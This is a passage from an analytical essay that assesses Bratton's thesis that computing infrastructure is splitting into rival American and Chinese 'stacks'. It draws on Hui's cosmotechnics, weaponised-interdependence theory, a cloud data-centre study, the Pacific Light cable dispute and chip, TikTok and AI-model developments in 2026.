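The stacks might also be dividing along the lines of old civilisations, in which case culture would explain the division better than computing does. The philosopher Yuk Hui has done most to develop the idea that cultures differ in their ways of being technological. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) defines cosmotechnics as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities", whether in craft or art. He presents an antinomy, a pair of opposed statements that each have a claim to be true. The thesis is that technology is universal, because people everywhere extend their memory and organs with tools. The antithesis is that particular cosmologies enable and limit technology, so there are many cosmotechnics.

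Hui uses the story of Pao Ding, a butcher in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*. A good butcher replaces his knife every year because he cuts through tendons, but Pao Ding has kept his for nineteen years. He guides the blade through the gaps in the animal's joints and credits this to the Dao, or "way", more than to his skill. Hui takes the story to mean that perfecting a technique need not mean perfecting the tool. He says one ancient example is not enough, and he wants every non-European culture to work out the history of its own cosmotechnics.

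Bratton rejects this approach in the Long Now essay. He names cosmotechnics among several "gestures toward pluralism" that treat planetary computation as one culture's domination of the rest. At their most extreme, he says, they imagine a clash of "reified civilizations", such as Western and Chinese, each with a fixed essence and its own way of being technological. He draws instead on the biological idea that unrelated species can evolve similar features under similar pressures. He concedes that the stacks divide along the boundaries of much older blocs, but argues that these blocs increasingly rest on similar platform structures and compete so directly because they are alike.

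The criticism fits some writers better than it fits Hui. In the 2017 essay Hui had already denied that he was "substantializing tradition" and distinguished his project from that of Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian nationalist thinker. He does not reject modern technology or think that anyone can restore what came before it. He goes further in the preface to *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), where he writes that planetary thinking must surpass both the nation-state and the *Grossraum*, Schmitt's great space. In the sixth chapter he criticises Dugin's use of Schmitt and asks whether a multipolar world that includes Eurasia is "merely an ideology". The Berggruen Institute, which houses Bratton's programme, supported Hui's research on the planetary in 2021 and 2022.

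Neither Bratton nor Hui thinks that the existing stacks express separate cultures. In 2017 Hui wanted a politics that would be more than the same geopolitics with China or Russia dominant, and a Chinese stack built like the American one would hardly satisfy him. Bratton sees the similarity between the stacks as convergence and as a new material basis for societies everywhere, while Hui sees it as the result of a history in which Western technology defeated China, Japan and other Asian civilisations. Hui thinks other technological futures are still possible. Their disagreement is about what could replace the stacks, and it mostly does not affect Bratton's account of why they are dividing.

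Vertical Atlas, the book in which "On Hemispherical Stacks" first appeared, treats Bratton's and Hui's ideas as compatible. It names *The Stack* as its "primary inspiration" and also adopts Hui's cosmotechnics. It uses Bratton's model to trace digital systems from the user down to the mine, and Hui's ideas to question whether Big Tech's "mono-technological" world is the only one available.

Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute, gives the thesis a more cultural reading than Bratton does. He writes that the conflict between the stacks is partly about AI models that reflect different "political, cultural and civilizational values". As support, he recalls asking the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether state censorship would distort the training of Chinese models. Lee answered that models everywhere would reflect their region's values. The censored material might be criticism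 of the Party in China, sensitive speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy against the Prophet in the Islamic world. Gardels says that Lee "basically recognized" the idea of hemispherical stacks in this answer, though Lee did not make the connection himself.

Lee's point is about which answers a model gives or refuses. A company can filter one model differently for different markets, or retrain it, without separate chips, clouds or mines, so a single shared stack could support different regional values. Gardels's essay also quotes Nguyen's opposite view, which is closer to Bratton's: "culture is not what is being exported; technology stacks are".

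### One planet

Bratton also claims that the divided stacks still share one planet. The passage on "conjoined futures" that he reprints for Long Now describes a universal history that no single region writes and that would come from "the difficult coordination of a common planetary interior". He adds that computation helped to reveal that the world had never had an outside, rather than abolishing one. Climate science is again the model case, because carbon emitted under one stack warms the territory of the others.

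This is consistent, since rivals can control separate systems and still share an atmosphere. But premise 1 creates a difficulty. If governing means sensing, modelling and acting back, then governing the climate means doing all three for the whole planet, and in a world of enclosed stacks there is nobody to act on that scale. Sensing could also suffer if rival powers stopped sharing their measurements. Bratton calls the coordination difficult but doesn't explain how it would come about. He told FARSIGHT only that he expects a new stability around a multipolar arrangement, perhaps in the next decade.

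Hui sees the same problem and is less hopeful. In *Machine and Sovereignty* he describes two paths for cybernetics, the science of systems that regulate themselves by feedback. One perfects the nation-state with a network of AI systems, and the other builds a "digital earth" that transcends the nation-state. He thinks the first has made the second look almost impractical.

The strict identity claim would add to Bratton's difficulties, because if the division of power were the division of computation, rival powers could not compute anything in common until they stopped being rivals. The weaker claim allows them to share some systems while they fight over others. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by exchanging weather data through the World Meteorological Organization during the Cold War.

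## Whether the stacks are separating: evidence of division and of continued integration

A theoretical objection to Bratton's fourth premise, that rival powers enclose the layers they can control, is that rivalry can also be a reason to keep trading. A country that makes something its rival cannot replace, such as the most advanced chips, can threaten to withhold it only while the rival still depends on the supply. If it ends the supply, it gives up that leverage.

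### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this leverage in "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper in the journal International Security. They start from how networks grow. A bank gains most from the payment system that other banks already use, so newcomers join the largest hubs, making them larger still. Most hubs of finance and the internet arose in the United States and Western Europe, mainly because companies there started early.

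A state with legal power over a hub can use it in two ways, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. In the first, the state watches what passes through the hub, as the US National Security Agency did where undersea cables come ashore. In the second, the state cuts someone off, as the Trump administration did in 2018 when it used SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange payments, to shut Iran out of international finance.

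Both effects require the target to stay connected. The owner of a hub can't spy on traffic that has moved elsewhere, and can carry out a threat to disconnect someone only once. Under the theory, the owner therefore has a reason to threaten disconnection often but rarely carry it out.

The usual reply is that each use of a chokepoint gives its targets, and anyone else watching, a reason to build a substitute. Farrell and Newman expected alternative hubs to appear, and *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) reviews the attempts to build them. Russia has worked for a decade on a "sovereign internet" without achieving it. France started a sovereign cloud in 2009 and closed it in 2020. China's alternative to SWIFT has made little progress, but Huawei's 5G equipment and TikTok became serious competitors abroad, and Chinese cloud companies grew large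 enough at home to compete with American ones.

So the reply works best for a target with a very large home market. It also changes Bratton's premise, because a power that depends on a layer has more reason to enclose it than the power that controls it does.

### Cloud data centres in 37 countries

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then asked why a country comes to depend on one power's hubs rather than the other's. They studied cloud computing, in which three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) have roughly 70 per cent of the world market and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) have much of the rest. They counted 526 "availability zones" belonging to these companies as of October 2023, each made up of roughly one to three large data centres with their own power and cooling. Of these zones, 73 were in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other places,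 including Hong Kong. American companies owned 219 of those 316, and Chinese companies owned 97.

The researchers compared three explanations. Cloud companies might follow trade. The United States and China might push their own hubs into other countries and keep each other's out. Or the host governments might decide, favouring data centres from friendly countries over those from hostile ones.

Trade and security are hard to separate, because countries trade more with their friends. The researchers therefore put both into one equation:

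ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · imports + β₂ · exports + β₃ · cooperation + β₄ · conflict

Here p is the probability that a given zone in a country belongs to an American company. Imports and exports compare the country's trade with the United States to its trade with China. Cooperation is 1 for NATO members and other designated US allies, −1 for members and observers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body that includes China, and 0 for the rest. Conflict is 1 if the country has been on the other side from the United States in a militarised dispute since 1990, −1 if it has been on the other side from China, and 0 if neither. Because the equation already includes trade, β₃ and β₄ measure the effect of security relations apart from any effect they have through trade.

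On a rough measure of fit, the trade variables alone accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation, the security variables alone for 36 per cent, and the two together for 49 per cent. Countries that imported relatively more from the United States had more American zones, and so did US allies. Exports made no clear difference, which suggests that data centres follow customers more than they create trade. Conflict had the largest effect, by a small margin. The published coefficients imply that, other things being equal, a past dispute with the United States would lower a zone's chance of being American from two in three to a little under half.

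The result for conflict is also the researchers' main evidence about whether great powers or host governments decide where hubs are built. A great power that wants influence might build hubs in countries it is in conflict with, and China did sponsor an Alibaba data centre in Manila while Chinese and Philippine ships were clashing at sea. If host governments decide, they should keep an adversary's hubs out, and this is the pattern in the data. Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States and has no formal alliance with Washington, but all its zones are American. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that trade and host governments' choices explain the location of hubs better than great-power rivalry does.

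The researchers make a weaker case against rivalry than for trade. Finland, Norway and Sweden have only American zones, but the figures cannot show whether an ally chose them freely or under American pressure. When they added a separate term for each country, the effects of trade and security kept their direction but lost statistical significance. The map has also changed since 2023, when Malaysia and Thailand had only Chinese zones. Amazon opened data-centre regions in Malaysia in August 2024 and in Thailand in January 2025.

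Countries seem to sort themselves partly by security, which supports Bratton. But he describes a stack as something a great power steers, and here the countries inside the supposed sphere did much of the steering. Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect great powers to have more control over networks that depend on a few physical sites, such as chipmaking, but they did not test this.

### The Pacific Light cable

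Undersea cables also depend on particular sites, because they have to come ashore and a government can refuse the landing. *Gateways, Sieves, and Domes* (de Seta, 2021), which uses Bratton's model to analyse Chinese internet infrastructure, begins with a cable that ran into this problem. In 2016 Google and Facebook joined a Hong Kong company to lay the Pacific Light Cable Network, 12,971 kilometres of fibre from the Los Angeles area to Hong Kong. The Hong Kong company was to control four of the six fibre pairs.

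Then Dr. Peng, a Beijing broadband company, bought the partner. US officials concluded that Dr. Peng, though not owned by the state, worked on sensitive government projects that included surveillance networks. By early 2020 the cable was on the seabed and ready for use, but a security panel led by the Justice Department would not approve the connection to Hong Kong. Google and Facebook dropped Hong Kong from their application and settled for branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. In December 2021 the Justice Department recommended licensing both under security agreements, and the Federal Communications Commission did so soon afterwards.

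De Seta adds three terms to Bratton's vocabulary. A gateway is a shortcut between layers and across jurisdictions, such as the QR codes that let Chinese tourists pay through Alipay abroad. A sieve filters or redirects traffic. A dome is the image of a sovereign, enclosed system that a state presents at home and abroad. In these terms, the cable was a gateway that American regulators turned into a sieve, and its route changed because it lay between an American dome and a Chinese one.

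The dome is the most useful of the three because de Seta argues that its edges do not match the connections underneath. China has blocked Facebook since 2009, but a decade later it was still the company's fifth-largest market by revenue, thanks to an advertising partner in Shenzhen. The cable still crosses the Pacific, and data from Los Angeles can reach Hong Kong by other routes. Washington blocked one direct link and made Taiwan and the Philippines more important as hubs, but did not separate the two networks.

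De Seta also criticises the thesis by name. He works from a 2018 essay by Bratton, published in a volume for the Guangzhou Triennial four years before the *Vertical Atlas* text with the same main title. In de Seta's account, the essay names American, Chinese and European stacks. He welcomes the plurality but objects that the name "hemispherical stacks" still suggests a split in two. He prefers to picture several domes that jostle and sometimes intersect, so a place can be under more than one.

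### Four layers in 2026

Events in 2026 give a rough check on four of Bratton's layers. Each has some evidence on both sides.

| Layer | Event in 2026 | Evidence of separation | Evidence of continued ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | May: Nvidia reports its share of China's AI-chip market | The share has fallen to zero | The US considers some exports case by case |
| Cloud | November: the US investigation of Megaspeed continues | Washington polices chip sales outside China | Southeast Asia remains a possible route to US chips |
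| Interface | January: TikTok's US business moves to a joint venture | American and allied investors take control | ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent and licenses its algorithm |
| User | March: Cursor releases a model built on Kimi | Several governments bar Chinese AI from official devices | A US company's product relies on a Chinese model |

The evidence of separation is strongest for chips. Tech Newsday's *Nvidia says its China AI chip market share has dropped to zero* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*, he had earlier described a fall in market share from 95 per cent and blamed both governments. Washington banned exports of the best chips, and Beijing warned state-linked firms against buying Nvidia's products. In May 2026 Huang told CNBC, in a report that Ubirata Online reposted, that Nvidia had "largely conceded"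 the market to Huawei. The reply to Farrell and Newman predicts this substitution.

Huang was arguing for looser controls, so he had a reason to stress the loss. Market share also counts only new sales, so it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad. According to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market*, the United States moved from a blanket ban to case-by-case decisions in 2026, and the authorities have arrested people for trying to export H200s, one of the restricted chips, to China. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart some of the AI chips that Huawei offers as a substitute and found components from Taiwan and South Korea.

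Nvidia held the chokepoint and wanted to keep selling, much as the theoretical objection predicts. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), Jessica Liao describes Huang's long effort to stay welcome in Washington, Taipei and Beijing at once. She compares the Chinese market to Tolkien's ring, which its wearer could hardly take off. The effort ended on 12 November 2026, when Huang resigned amid a scandal, as Nvidia announced.

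The positions are reversed in minerals, because China dominates the refining of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping new export controls on them. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, Beijing suspended the new controls until 10 November 2026, which suggests that it did not want only to enclose its own stack. By then the US government was already paying to develop an alternative supply. It had agreed in July 2025 to take a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine.

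The evidence on the Cloud layer is thinner. American officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, helped Chinese companies get around export controls. On the day Huang resigned, the technology analyst Nick Patience wrote that the Justice Department's inquiry was still running and raised questions about the region's whole supply channel. The investigation does not prove that Megaspeed did anything wrong, but it does suggest that Washington's concern extends beyond China's border, since a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in a neighbouring country.

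The United States and China are both building data centres at home. *Geopolitical ecologies of cloud capitalism* (Kollar and Stokols, 2025) compares China's state-led programme to move data centres to inland provinces with the American reliance on companies, public subsidies and fragmented local regulation. Domestic construction makes it easier for the two stacks to separate, but both countries can build at home without separating them.

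TikTok shows that an app ban can be incomplete. Congress voted in 2024 to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. Under the settlement that took effect in January 2026, a new company with mostly non-Chinese owners runs the American service, and Oracle looks after its data. The new company retrains a recommendation algorithm licensed from ByteDance. The app looks much the same, so the Interface changed little while ownership and data storage moved. After American pressure, TikTok had already switched its business outside China from Alibaba's cloud to Amazon's in 2021.

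At the User layer, which includes AI agents, some technology moves from China to the United States. In March 2026 the American company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its new coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. American programmers were using a system built on a Chinese model in a year when Nvidia could sell almost nothing in China, though one product doesn't show how common this is.

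The economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026) explains the contrast in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* by arguing that governments can restrict access to hardware, but software crosses borders too easily to be fully separated. The four cases mostly fit this explanation. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, while a company can download a model's parameters in an afternoon. Ownership and data storage fall in between, because a court can order a company to change them.

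### Two empires or many suppliers

In a Foreign Affairs article published on 20 October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt see two blocs and call AI an imperial technology. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) carried a Chinese translation. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but advanced AI needs scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital, and a few companies in two countries control the best models. Everyone else builds on services whose owners could raise the price or withdraw them overnight. On this view, a country below a certain level of energy, capital and computing power cannot compete.

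The three authors describe two empires with opposite weaknesses. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing grid and too few minerals of its own, while China has ample electricity and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. They treat this as a test of which empire can last. The imbalance is also a reason for the two to keep trading, since each has what the other lacks.

Tugendhat and Ahlberg, in *The Two Empires of AI*, also count two sovereign powers, because they require such a power to be able to design, train, run, secure and deploy its own advanced systems. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, is more worried about everyone else, who has little say in how the technology is built and governed. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, accepts that the contest is between two countries but adds that private laboratories increasingly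 rival states, which does not fit easily with the idea that companies are enclosed by their home powers.

Other writers put more weight on the ties that remain. *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes "swing countries" such as Kazakhstan, which is in a "very precarious spot" because it takes investment from both sides. The Brazil-based legal scholar Luca Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, argues that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries because AI supply chains are so specialised and expensive. He recommends interoperability, the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together, though the great powers may not allow it.

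Of these writers, only de Seta discusses Bratton's thesis by name. Lehdonvirta and colleagues do not cite him, and the others write about empires, blocs or sovereignty, so their work is relevant to his thesis but is not an assessment of it.

This evidence gives little support to the multipolar version of the thesis. The cloud census counted only six companies, all American or Chinese, so it could not have found an Indian, Gulf or European stack. But it left out other companies because those six held the vast majority of the public cloud market in each country.
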